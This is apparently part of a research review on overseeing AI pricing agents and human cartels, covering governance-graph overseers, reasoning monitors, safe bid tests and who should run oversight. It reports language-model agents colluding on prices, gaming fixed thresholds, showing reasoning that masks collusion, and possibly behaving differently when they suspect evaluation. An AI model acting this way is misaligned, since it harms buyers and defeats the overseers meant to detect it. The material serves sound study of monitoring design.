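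Garra also added a third seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. With the cautious prompt, the two agents' average price fell to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.39. Some of this fall came from ordinary competition with an extra seller. Regulators could rarely copy the method, because they would need someone to sell real goods.

### Governance graphs

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested an overseer with more powers in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms made two products and could collude by dividing the products between them. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs used the same model for both firms, and three used different models. Each version of the market had 90 runs.

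The overseer enforced a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can then be warned, fined or suspended, with set routes back to good standing.

1. A simple program, not a language model, checks the firms' output. It looks for sudden moves in the same direction, unusually similar output over several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
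2. If these signals cross fixed thresholds, the program opens a case, and published rules determine the next move in the graph.
3. A second program checks that the graph permits the move, applies it and adds it to a permanent log.
4. Both firms receive a notice in their next prompt about their status, the penalties and how to recover.

A warning costs nothing. Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A firm that behaves better for two rounds in a row earns a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level.

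To measure dominance, the overseer squares each firm's share of a product's output and adds the squares. Two firms with equal shares score 0.5. If one firm makes 80 units and the other makes 5, their shares are 94% and 6%, and the score is 0.89. A firm gets no relief from its fines until the score falls to 0.65, or a split of about 77% to 23%.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out when such a system should deter collusion:

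probability of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion

If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $300 and the overseer acts half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $600.

They compared this overseer with a market that had no rules and one where the prompt banned collusion. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
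|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average score for all six pairs of models. The overseer issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it sanctioned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It also blocked 244 suspension requests because the suspicious conduct had not lasted long enough.

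However, the score measures only dominance and specialisation, which the overseer also monitors. The firms may therefore have learned to avoid the conduct that led to fines without competing harder. Two firms could each make both products, get a low score and still restrict total output to keep prices up. Total profit fell by 16%, but part of that fall came from fines, so it does not show how much buyers saved.

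The researchers chose the fines and credits in trial runs and fixed them before the reported tests. This makes a lucky result less likely, although the settings may not suit a different market. The tests included no group of firms known to be competing, so it is unknown how often this overseer would fine an innocent firm.

### Whether a written ban works

Banning collusion in the agents' prompts would be much cheaper than running a system of fines, but the evidence on whether it works conflicts. In the Cournot market, the ban had little effect overall, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms the average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same model in a market where sellers set prices. When they told two patient sellers to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04.

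The type of market may explain the difference. An agent that sets prices can obey a ban by charging less. In the Cournot market, a firm that concentrates on the product it makes more cheaply may look efficient rather than collusive, so the agent may not classify this as banned conduct.

A price of 1.04 is not really a success either, because it is 29% below the competitive level and barely covers the cost of 1. Keppo and colleagues also point out that firms have little reason to add such an instruction, and that an authority would struggle to check whether they had.

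### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language-model agents can write out their reasoning before they set a price, so an overseer could search it for signs of collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether this reasoning matches what agents do. The study ran nine models in the two-seller market and eight of them in a three-seller version, with six to ten runs per model in each.

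One measure scores how closely the influences an agent describes match those in the price data. In the three-seller market, Lee and Park recorded which rivals each agent mentioned, then tested whether those rivals' past prices helped predict the agent's next price. The scores are best read as a ranking, because a run in which all six links between sellers matched should score 1 under the paper's formula but is listed as 0.68.

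The other measure is intent. Lee and Park separately labelled each agent's text and prices as competitive, cooperative or neutral, then calculated how far the two sets of labels differed, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They report this for the two-seller market.

| Model | Collusion index, three sellers | Match of influences, three sellers | Mismatch of intent, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
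| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.55 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −0.59 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.68 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.57 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The models that colluded most did not have the least accurate reasoning. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately, yet still earned more than a competitive seller would. An overseer looking for mismatches between agents' reasoning and conduct would probably not have flagged it. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard on its own, and that regulators should rely mainly on price outcomes.

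The reasoning can still be useful. When the Claude models wrote about cooperating, they also priced cooperatively, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have spotted the coordination from the text alone. They did not test a detector that sorts runs into collusive and competitive ones, so they report no recall or false-positive rate for reading the text. The intent labels are also crude. A price counts as cooperative only if it is higher than the rival's last price, so two sellers that both held the monopoly price would be labelled neutral.

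Lee and Park's collusion figures are less reliable for two sellers than for three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages an index of 1.04 with one prompt, where 1 is the monopoly profit, although no pair of sellers can earn more than that. The paper gives the competitive and monopoly profits as 0.183 and 0.316, but its demand formula implies about 0.223 and 0.337. If Lee and Park scored the runs against the stated profits, two perfectly competitive sellers would get an index of 0.3 instead of 0.

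Garra's experiment gives another reason to be careful with text as evidence. Garra found 1,610 sentences about price wars in the plans of unregulated sellers, 503 in the plans of sellers given the warning and 670 in the plans of sellers facing expected damages, and concludes that both interventions reduced such talk. But the first figure appears to come from 42 runs and the others from 14 each, which would be about 38 sentences per run without a regulator, 36 with the warning and 48 with damages. An overseer that counted these sentences could not have told from them that the damages were bringing prices down.

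### Collusion between agents that differ

Most of these experiments pair sellers that have the same goals and data. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ, using a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

They start from a standard theory in which sellers end their collusion for good after a price cut. A seller will hold the high price only if it values the next round's profit at no less than a certain fraction of this round's:

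minimum patience = (profit from undercutting − collusive profit) / (profit from undercutting − competitive profit)

If a seller would earn 36 by undercutting, 30 by colluding and 22 by competing, it will keep colluding only if it values next period's profit at no less than 6/14, or 0.43, of the same profit today. This minimum discount factor rises to 0.6 if the rival notices only half of all price cuts. Collusion should therefore be harder to sustain when one seller is impatient or cannot see the other's prices.

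| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price, as reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model | 1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| Language model and fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 | 2% | 2% |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 8% |
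| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The last column corrects for the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Lee and Park calculate 1.37 for three sellers, and the same demand formula gives about 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The five agents never settled on a common price, so 1.51 is the average of the lowest final prices, and even that average was 15% above the competitive price. Adding sellers made coordination slower and less stable but did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

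The result for Q-learning is uncertain too. Keppo and colleagues argue that the two kinds of software cannot read each other's signals, but they ran the two together for only 1,000 rounds. In the simulations Harrington cites, Q-learning sellers needed about 165,000 rounds to learn to collude.

Differences in patience and data seem to affect collusion more than differences in the model. The larger and smaller DeepSeek models colluded almost as much as an identical pair, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that firms using models from different companies colluded about as much as firms with matching models. A regulator therefore could not rely on sellers choosing different model suppliers to prevent collusion.

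A more capable model also made collusion less fragile. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one seller was impatient, and 42% above it when only one could see past prices. Each condition had only five runs, but all three figures are higher than the 22% that two identical DeepSeek agents reached.

Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated two Q-learning sellers and varied how often both changed their prices at the same moment. Sellers that updated at different times generally colluded less, but the effect was small when each seller could see the other's current price.

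They relate this to petrol prices. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, and most research on the scheme finds signs of higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made petrol prices public without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition improved.

These findings weaken the case for watching every agent market equally closely, but not the case for having an overseer, since overcharges of 7–10% would still be expensive for buyers. An overseer could start with markets where a few patient sellers see one another's prices. It might also reduce overcharges somewhat without penalties, by limiting the data that rivals share or adding random delays to price changes.

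### AI speculators

Agents can also collude by trading less aggressively. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market in which several speculators had private information about an asset's value. Trading heavily on this information moves the price and reveals the information, which leaves less profit for everyone. The speculators used reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Without any agreement or communication, they learned to earn more than they would under competition.

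The trading programs colluded in two ways. When random trading was light, they could tell from prices whether one of them had traded too aggressively, and the others punished it. When random trading was heavy, they colluded because of a bias in how they learned. An aggressive strategy can lose money through bad luck, and a program that drops it too soon may never discover that it was profitable on average. The researchers call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

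An overseer that looked for punishment would find only the first kind. Testing programs one at a time would reveal neither kind, because each program adapts to the others, as *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) points out. Both kinds make markets less liquid and prices less informative.

Newer work by the group lets speculators plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how they could exploit investors who buy because prices are rising. According to Goldstein's summary of the simulations, the speculators learn to buy heavily at the same time, which creates a bubble, and then to sell together, which ends in a crash-like fall. A market regulator could look for this pattern, but many agents can also sell at once because they are reacting to the same bad news. None of this trading research tests an overseer, so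 it shows a possible problem but not how well anyone could detect it.

### What the simulations leave out

Tests of the damages scheme and the governance graph have used only two sellers of one or two products. A real agent market could have thousands of each, and an overseer would first have to work out which sellers compete with one another. The tested models are also no longer the strongest available, and the GPT-5-mini results suggest that stronger ones may collude more.

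Both overseers also had information that a real regulator would lack. Garra's regulator knew the competitive price exactly. If it had estimated 1.60 instead of 1.47, an error of 9%, two sellers charging 1.73 would have paid a penalty of about 1.5 per round instead of 5.2, and prices up to 1.60 would have drawn no penalty. The simulated costs also never changed. If the cost of a unit rose from 1 to 1.13, the competitive price would rise to about 1.59, and a regulator that still used 1.47 would start to penalise honest sellers.

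Nobody in these experiments had a stake in defeating the overseer. The agents pursued profit, but no owner rewrote their prompts to avoid sanctions or studied past penalties to find the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds in their study. Garra's formula would be just as vulnerable, since a firm that worked it out could aim for a price of 1.65.

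## How watched firms and agents adapt to a detector

Most of the cartels used to test screens had little reason to expect screening. Once an authority starts using a screen, firms can change their conduct, which may make the screen less accurate. The harm depends on how far the risk of detection falls and on what firms give up to lower it.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A firm that cares only about profit will collude if the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. Enforcement therefore deters it only if:

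probability of detection × penalty > gain from collusion

Suppose a firm gains €1 million from collusion, keeps it even if the authority catches it, and then faces a €4 million penalty. The probability of detection has to exceed 25% to deter the firm. A screen that raises the probability to 30% makes the expected penalty €1.2 million, which is more than the gain. If firms adapt and the probability falls to 15%, the expected penalty drops to €600,000, and the penalty would have to exceed about €6.7 million to deter collusion again.

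*Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) cites studies that estimate a cartel's chance of being detected and convicted at around 10–20% a year. At those rates, a fixed fine would have to exceed five to ten times the cartel's yearly gain to deter it. The estimates are uncertain because they have to account for undiscovered cartels.

### Violations that return in a new form

Regulators cannot raise penalties without limit, since laws cap fines and firms can go bankrupt. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator with limited penalties and a firm that can redesign a violation after the regulator catches it. The regulator then has to detect the new version.

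Suppose a violation earns a firm €60,000 a month, each penalty is €150,000 and each redesign costs €100,000. The firm's choice depends on how long the regulator takes to recognise each version.

| Months to recognise a version | Profit from the first version | Profit from each redesign | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €210,000 | €110,000 | Keeps redesigning |
| 5 | €150,000 | €50,000 | Keeps redesigning |
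| 4 | €90,000 | −€10,000 | Stops once caught |
| 2 | −€30,000 | −€130,000 | Never starts |

A regulator that speeds up from six months to five handles more cases, but the firm still breaks the rules all year. Harm falls only when the regulator gets close to four months. Jin and colleagues likewise find that investment in AI monitoring below a certain threshold can add to the workload without reducing harm. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI. In the example, if AI halved the cost of a redesign, redesigning would be profitable again at four months.

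False alerts make this worse when people have to review what the software flags, because time spent on innocent cases delays the review of real ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that a low false-positive rate can matter as much as more intensive detection. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article with a similar argument, predicts the same contest in phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the conduct is more clearly illegal.

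### How a screen can strengthen a cartel

A badly chosen screen can hold together a cartel that would otherwise collapse. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, show this in a model where the same firms bid for one contract after another. Each firm knows its own costs and may know something about its rivals'. The lowest bid wins, and all bids then become public. At a set date, the authority tests each firm's recent bids and investigates any firm that fails, which then faces an expected penalty. The firms know the test and can plan around it.

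Suppose two firms have no costs and the buyer will pay at most €100,000 per contract. If they collude and share the work equally, each earns an average of €50,000 per contract. A firm that undercuts the other earns nearly €100,000 once, after which competition drives profits to zero. If the firms value profit from the next contract at only 40% of profit from this one, permanent collusion is worth about €83,000 to each. Both would rather undercut, so the cartel cannot last.

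Now suppose the authority investigates both firms whenever the winning price changes abruptly. Undercutting starts a price war, which the screen detects as a structural break, and the firm that undercut also faces a penalty. A large enough penalty deters both firms from cutting their prices, giving the cartel the punishment for undercutting that it lacked.

### Safe tests

A safe test avoids this problem because a competitive firm, given enough data, passes it almost surely, whatever the market conditions and even if its rivals collude. Ortner and colleagues call a firm competitive if each of its bids is the most profitable for that contract, given how the others bid. The regret audit described earlier uses a similar idea.

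One of their safe tests checks for too many near-ties. A firm that often loses by a tiny margin could have won many more contracts by cutting its bids slightly, so a competitive firm would not keep bidding that way. Another checks for too few near-ties, the gap in the bids described earlier. A cartel that spreads out its bids to pass the first test may therefore fail the second.

The proof that safe tests do not make new kinds of collusion possible has four steps.

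1. Any firm can pass a safe test by bidding competitively, whatever its rivals do.
2. A cartel therefore cannot use the test to threaten a member that breaks the agreement.
3. The worst the other members can do is compete with that firm, which they could also have done without the test.
4. So any collusion that survives under the test could also have survived without it, apart from a small effect of false positives that disappears as the data grow.

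The test can require a lot of data. Suppose preparing a bid costs at least 2% of the maximum price, and a firm fails the test if it loses by less than 0.1% of that price in more than 25% of tenders. Under the paper's formula, a competitive firm's chance of failing is at most 9% after 119 tenders, 1.8% after 200 and 0.03% after 400. One frequent bidder in the Ticino cartel took about six years to make 119 bids.

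Several familiar screens are not safe.

| What the screen looks for | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A structural break in prices | No | A competitive firm's bids can also shift when a cartel around it has a price war |
| A low coefficient of variation or high relative distance | Probably not | It judges the whole tender, including rivals' bids |
| Firms that respond differently to the same costs | No | A competitive firm facing a cartel bids differently from the cartel's members |
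| Bids that remain correlated after allowing for costs | Yes, if costs are otherwise independent | A competitive firm that talks to nobody bids independently |
| Too many near-ties | Yes, if preparing bids is costly | A competitive firm would bid slightly less |
| Too few near-ties | Yes | A competitive firm would bid slightly more |

An authority can still use an unsafe screen. If it investigates only firms that also fail a safe test, the combination is safe. It could run a cheap, familiar screen across a whole market and apply the more complex safe test only to the firms it flags.

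In a later version of *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and Kawai (2025) add that a safe test may use a firm's whole bidding record if it gives enough weight to recent bids. A firm that has recently competed must be able to pass even if it colluded earlier, although the authority could still punish the earlier collusion on other evidence.

### What safe tests let through

In the same model, a cartel that survives a safe test changes its bids to pass it. An authority that sees few alerts therefore cannot tell whether firms have stopped colluding or learned to collude within the test's limits.

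Those limits can still hurt a cartel. Without a test, two firms with equal costs may do best by both bidding the maximum price every time. Those bids would fail the near-tie test, so some winning bids have to be lower. Ortner and colleagues prove that this small loss of profit can destroy a cartel whose members were only just patient enough to sustain it.

The near-tie test would barely constrain a more patient cartel. Under the paper's formulas, such a cartel could keep the average winning price at 99.95% of the maximum with the settings in the example above. Even with the best settings, the test could not force that price below 99.75% if preparing a bid costs 2%. Adding the test for too few near-ties would constrain the cartel further, but the proof that a cartel can collapse covers only the near-tie test. An authority that relied on safe tests alone would rarely accuse a competitive firm,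 but it could miss very expensive collusion.

### Signs of adaptation in Japan

Ortner and colleagues also looked for adaptation in about 400 public tenders that the Japanese city of Tsuchiura held between May 2007 and October 2009. The median tender had five bidders and a winning bid of about $98,000. Earlier research had found evidence of collusion there. Very few bids were close to the best rival bid, and winning bids were seldom close to the maximum price. A cartel might bid this way to avoid common screens that flag tightly clustered bids.

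The researchers reasonably call this evidence suggestive, since they do not compare bids from before and after the firms learned of a screen. Cover bidders also have another reason to keep their bids away from the chosen winner's, and some of the same researchers have proposed elsewhere that a mediator who coordinates the bids could produce the gap. The pattern is therefore better evidence of collusion than of adaptation. As a clearer sign that firms respond to oversight, the researchers cite studies showing that mergers bunch just below the size at which regulators examine them more closely.

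### Strategic classification

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem, which *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes as a game between a jury and a contestant. The jury publishes a rule that sorts cases into two classes. The contestant sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change its measured features. A sensible jury therefore anticipates this response when choosing its rule.

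Suppose a screen gives every firm a suspicion score, with all honest firms below 60 and all colluding firms above it. Passing is worth €10,000 to a firm, and lowering its score costs €1,000 a point. If the authority clears firms with scores up to 60, colluding firms that start between 60 and 70 will pay to pass. If it clears only firms with scores up to 50, no colluding firm will find it worthwhile to lower its score enough to pass, but honest firms that start between 50 and 60 will have to pay up to €10,000 each to pass.

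*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that the best rule for an institution generally places a high burden on the people it judges. Some groups can also adapt more easily than others, so a stricter screen might mainly hurt small honest firms that cannot afford compliance staff.

More data will not always solve the problem. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a type of rule that software can learn from examples can become impossible to learn once people respond to it, even when both the rule and the costs of responding are simple. The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it will happen with any particular screen.

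### Whether hiding costs a cartel money

In the example with suspicion scores, a colluding firm lowers its score without doing any less harm. A real cartel may have to give up some profit to avoid detection. Harrington and Imhof argue that no cartel will do everything it can to avoid detection, because that would mean not raising its price. Suppose a cartel with sales of €10 million a year wants to charge 20% more. If it raises its price steadily over two years to avoid detection, instead of all at once, it collects about €2 million extra in that time rather than €4 million. The screen saves buyers about €2 million without catching anyone, although they pay the full overcharge afterwards.

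The Ticino road builders are a counterexample. Their written agreement favoured firms with little recent work and firms close to the site. These were probably also the firms with the lowest costs. Members calculated their bids before each weekly meeting and then adjusted them together. The ranking of the bids therefore followed costs, much as it would have under competition.

Imhof and colleagues applied two standard tests to 103 pairs of firms in this cartel. A test for correlated bids flagged 17 pairs, and a test for different responses to costs flagged 34. At least 52 pairs must therefore have passed both, although the paper gives the figure as 43, and yet the cartel had raised prices by an estimated 45% or more. In the year after the cartel, the test of responses to costs flagged 14 of 26 pairs, a larger share than during the cartel, though this sample is small.

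Giving each contract to the firm with the lowest costs made this cartel look competitive and also increased its profits. The argument that hiding reduces harm is therefore convincing for screens that measure how high prices are, but not for screens that check whether bids follow costs. However, the cartel ended before any Swiss screen existed, so it was not adapting to one.

### What each response costs

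An authority that retrains its screen on recent cases to catch new forms of collusion learns mostly about the firms it chooses to examine. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, model a market that switches unpredictably between risky periods, when violations are possible, and safe ones. Suppose monitoring costs €1,000 a day and prevents €5,000 of harm a day in a risky period. An authority that considers only today's costs and harm will monitor fully while it thinks the chance of a risky period is above 20%. Each day without a detection makes the market look safer, so the authority cuts back and is then slow to notice when the risk returns. Che and colleagues prove that, in the long run, such an authority does no better than one that ignores the data.

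Retraining can also teach a screen to treat cartel prices as normal. In Ticino, the lowest bids matched or exceeded the engineers' cost estimates during the cartel and were roughly 30 percentage points below them afterwards. The engineers had built the cartel's prices into their estimates, and a model trained on those prices could make the same mistake. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adds that measures against gaming can change how uncertain the authority is about the cost of gaming.

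In the model of Che and colleagues, the best policy keeps some monitoring in place even when a market looks safe, because the authority values what it may learn. Firms commit fewer violations as a result. Random audits can have a similar effect, and a cartel cannot avoid selection by making its bids look normal. Suppose an authority audits 2% of tenders at random and an audit exposes a rigged tender half the time. A cartel that rigs 50 tenders then has about a 39% chance of exposure, which is above the 25% needed in the first example. However, most audits find nothing and still burden honest firms, and the legal limits on searches without suspicion still apply.

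Secrecy protects the authority's advantage. In the same model, the authority gains nothing from using past detections if firms can see the same data, because they can work out how closely it is watching. But a screen can't deter firms that don't know about it, and a firm can't challenge evidence from a method it can't examine. The OECD says authorities should disclose their econometric methods and assumptions to the parties. Safe tests are easier to publish than most screens, since their guarantees already assume that firms know the test. An authority could publish its tests but keep secret which tenders it will audit.

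Several detectors are harder to evade than one. After testing their graph network, Imhof and colleagues recommend a range of methods because the signs of collusion vary so much between markets. Using several also produces more false alerts. If five detectors each flag 50% of rigged tenders and 5% of honest ones, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag 97% of the rigged tenders but also 23% of the honest ones. If the authority acts only when at least two detectors flag a tender, the figures fall to 81% and 2.3%. Real detectors would do less well, because their errors would often coincide.

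Leniency programmes reduce or cancel the penalty for cartel members who confess, with the largest reward for the first. They rely on what insiders know, so a cartel can't protect itself by disguising its bids. The drawback is that a guilty firm escapes punishment. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel.

Cartel members are also more likely to apply for leniency when they fear detection. Suppose a member expects another €1 million from collusion and faces a €4 million penalty. If the authority has a 15% chance of detecting the cartel, the expected penalty is €600,000, so staying silent is profitable. If there is also a 20% chance that a partner will confess first, the chance of being penalized rises to 32% and the expected penalty to €1.28 million, so confessing becomes the better choice. Screening can prompt such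 confessions. Harrington and Imhof report that it helped justify a dawn raid on cement makers in South Africa, which led to leniency applications and convictions. Authorities have reason to want more applications because, according to the OECD, they fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

### What AI agents change

A human cartel may wait years to learn which conduct led to a fine. An agent that completes one transaction a second sees 86,400 results a day, and it learns something about the overseer from each hold or fine among them. Evasion can arise without anyone intending it, because software that learns by trial and error will do less of whatever reduces its profit. If the overseer penalises a marker, the marker may disappear while prices stay high. An overseer could reveal less by announcing some penalties in batches, but honest owners would then wait longer to find out what their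 agents had done wrong.

Faster trading could also help the authority. An agent might take part in 400 tenders in minutes, which would give a safe test enough data much sooner than in road building. But an honest agent that priced badly could fail the test, as with the regret audit.

A penalised agent can return under a new name with a clean record. Debarment works on companies partly because they cannot easily do the same. For example, the World Bank barred Colas Madagascar for two years for collusion and fraud in an airport project. Idowu and colleagues add that no accepted standard defines when a modified agent becomes a new one.

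If an agent has only its name to lose and a new name is free, even certain detection will not deter its owner. If the agent must instead leave a deposit, and a fraud would earn €200 with a 30% chance of detection, the deposit has to exceed about €667 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Larger deposits would deter larger frauds but would also keep out honest sellers with little money. Attaching penalties to a verified owner avoids some of this problem, provided the owner cannot easily set up new companies.

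Copying also makes it harder to decide what to correct. If a thousand shops run copies of the same agent and one copy learns to collude, suspending that copy leaves 999 others that may do the same. An effective remedy might have to change the supplier's model, but the supplier may have had no part in the collusion. The cause could be one shop's instructions or the behaviour of its rivals.

Idowu and colleagues suggest extending leniency to agents by granting immunity to the first that reports collusion and hands over its logs. This would give each agent a reason to distrust the others. It could also reward false accusations, so an overseer would have to check the logs against market records. If the agents had drifted into high prices without any agreement, they might have no plan to reveal.

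Tests of agents may also become less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that one recent model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. An agent that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested could pass an audit based on test inputs and still collude in the market, so an authority would also need to check the prices real buyers paid.

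## Who should run the overseer

An overseer needs transaction records to check what real buyers paid, and in markets of AI agents the marketplaces would hold most of those records. Public authorities have the legal powers to act on the findings, and the agents' owners have the instructions and internal logs that may explain them. Whoever runs the overseer will therefore need data or legal support from the others.

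The table compares five possible operators. A self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA, is an industry body with legal duties to police its members. A licensed private overseer is a company that sells oversight under a government licence.

| Operator | View across markets | Incentive to find violations | Speed | Legal powers | Technical skill | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | Wide, if the law gives it the data | No stake in sales, but open to lobbying | Slow | Searches and fines | Often short of specialists | Courts and lawmakers |
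| Self-regulatory organisation | Its members' trading | Mixed, because members fund it | Medium | Discipline of members | Knows the industry well | A public regulator |
| Marketplace | Everything on its own site | Strong for fraud, weak for high prices | Immediate | Only what its contracts allow | High | Its owners and customers |
| Firm that deploys agents | Its own agents | Weak when collusion pays | Immediate | Control of its own agents | Varies | Anyone who can sue or fine it |
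| Licensed private overseer | Its own clients | Depends on who chooses it | Fast | What the government grants | Potentially high | The licensing agency |

### Regulators and industry bodies

A public regulator earns nothing from the trades it watches. It can search offices, impose fines and combine records from competing marketplaces. A firm that disagrees can go to court.

A regulator's main handicap is technical. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) notes that governments struggle to recruit AI engineers, and that those they do hire would still lack the incentives and support to invent new ways of regulating. But Korea's simple bid screen has the clearest record of completed cases, which suggests that a regulator may need data and investigators more than inventive engineers. This argument works well for screens that examine past tenders, but it is less convincing for an overseer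 that has to stop a fraud within seconds.

A self-regulatory organisation knows its industry better than a government regulator does and can charge its members for the cost of monitoring them, but it may also protect them. The Nasdaq dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar were members of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which was supposed to police them. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz made the pattern public in 1994. Two years later, the SEC concluded that the association had failed to enforce its rules properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it.

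Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the SEC stepped in and forced the association to reform. It can work with a strong public supervisor, but then the public needs a regulator skilled enough to notice when the industry body is failing. Agent markets would also need a law making membership compulsory. A broker that loses its membership can lose its business, but without such a law, the owner of a banned purchasing agent could move it to a marketplace outside the scheme.

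### Marketplaces and the firms that trade on them

A marketplace operator sees every offer, message and payment on its site and can hold a suspicious order before the money moves. It also has a good reason to stop fraud, because cheated buyers leave.

A marketplace that takes a commission can earn more when its sellers collude. Suppose it takes 5% of each sale. If competing sellers charge €100 and sell 10,000 units, the marketplace earns €50,000. If they collude to charge €120 and sell 9,000 units, it earns €54,000, and buyers pay €180,000 more for those units than they would have under competition. If the marketplace ran the overseer, it would lose €4,000 by ending the collusion.

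The risk of losing overcharged buyers should restrain a marketplace that has close rivals, especially since shopping agents could compare sites much faster than people do. But switching won't help buyers if the same sellers charge the same high prices on every site, and a marketplace that looks only at its own records may not know whether they do. A marketplace that also sells its own goods has a further conflict of interest, since it could hold its competitors' orders.

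The firms that deploy agents can read the agents' instructions and logs, and can switch them off without anyone's permission. This makes firms the natural first check on mistakes that cost them money, but they profit from collusion. Reid and colleagues point out that consumers and the market bear the cost, so they propose a shared agreement that would require every firm to monitor its agents.

One suggested test changes only what an agent's instructions say about monitoring, for example "this is production" or "you are being evaluated". If the agent then prices differently, its good behaviour under observation is little evidence of how it behaves unobserved. A firm could run this test cheaply, but would have little reason to report a bad result unless somebody else could repeat the test.

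### Licensed private overseers

Hadfield and Clark's answer to the shortage of public expertise is a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark describe how it would work.

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions.
2. Private regulators design ways to achieve those outcomes and apply for a licence.
3. Each firm in the regulated industry has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
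4. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

The licence is meant to hold the quality of regulation fixed, so that private regulators compete only on cost and efficiency. This competition would give them a reason to invest in better software. Governments could recognise the same private regulators while setting different goals, which would spare international firms some duplicate work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea for the most advanced AI models. It predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more of the governing, and proposes that private bodies compete to discover how.

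A private overseer needs clients, and clients may prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. They reply that a government would have to watch only five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 firms, and that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one that cheated. They also acknowledge that the government would still need technical experts and a proper budget, so the proposal would reduce the government's lack of technical skills as a problem but not remove it. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system might regulate.

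Changing who chooses the overseer would help more directly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In an experiment there by Esther Duflo and colleagues, auditors were randomly assigned to factories, were paid from a central pool and knew that some of their readings would be rechecked. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

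In a regulatory market, a government would also find it harder to judge private overseers of collusion than private regulators of self-driving cars, because it can count car accidents but not undetected cartels. An overseer that reported no collusion might be excellent or useless, and a licence based on the number of detected cartels would reward false alarms. The government would have to test overseers with planted cases, as a financial regulator could do for layering.

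Competition among overseers also divides the data. Suppose ten sellers collude by negotiating prices privately, and five use one overseer while five use another. Each overseer has the records of only half the cartel. Giving one company the whole market would solve this but end the competition that was supposed to improve the software. Requiring all overseers to share their logs seems better, though someone independent would then have to run the shared database.

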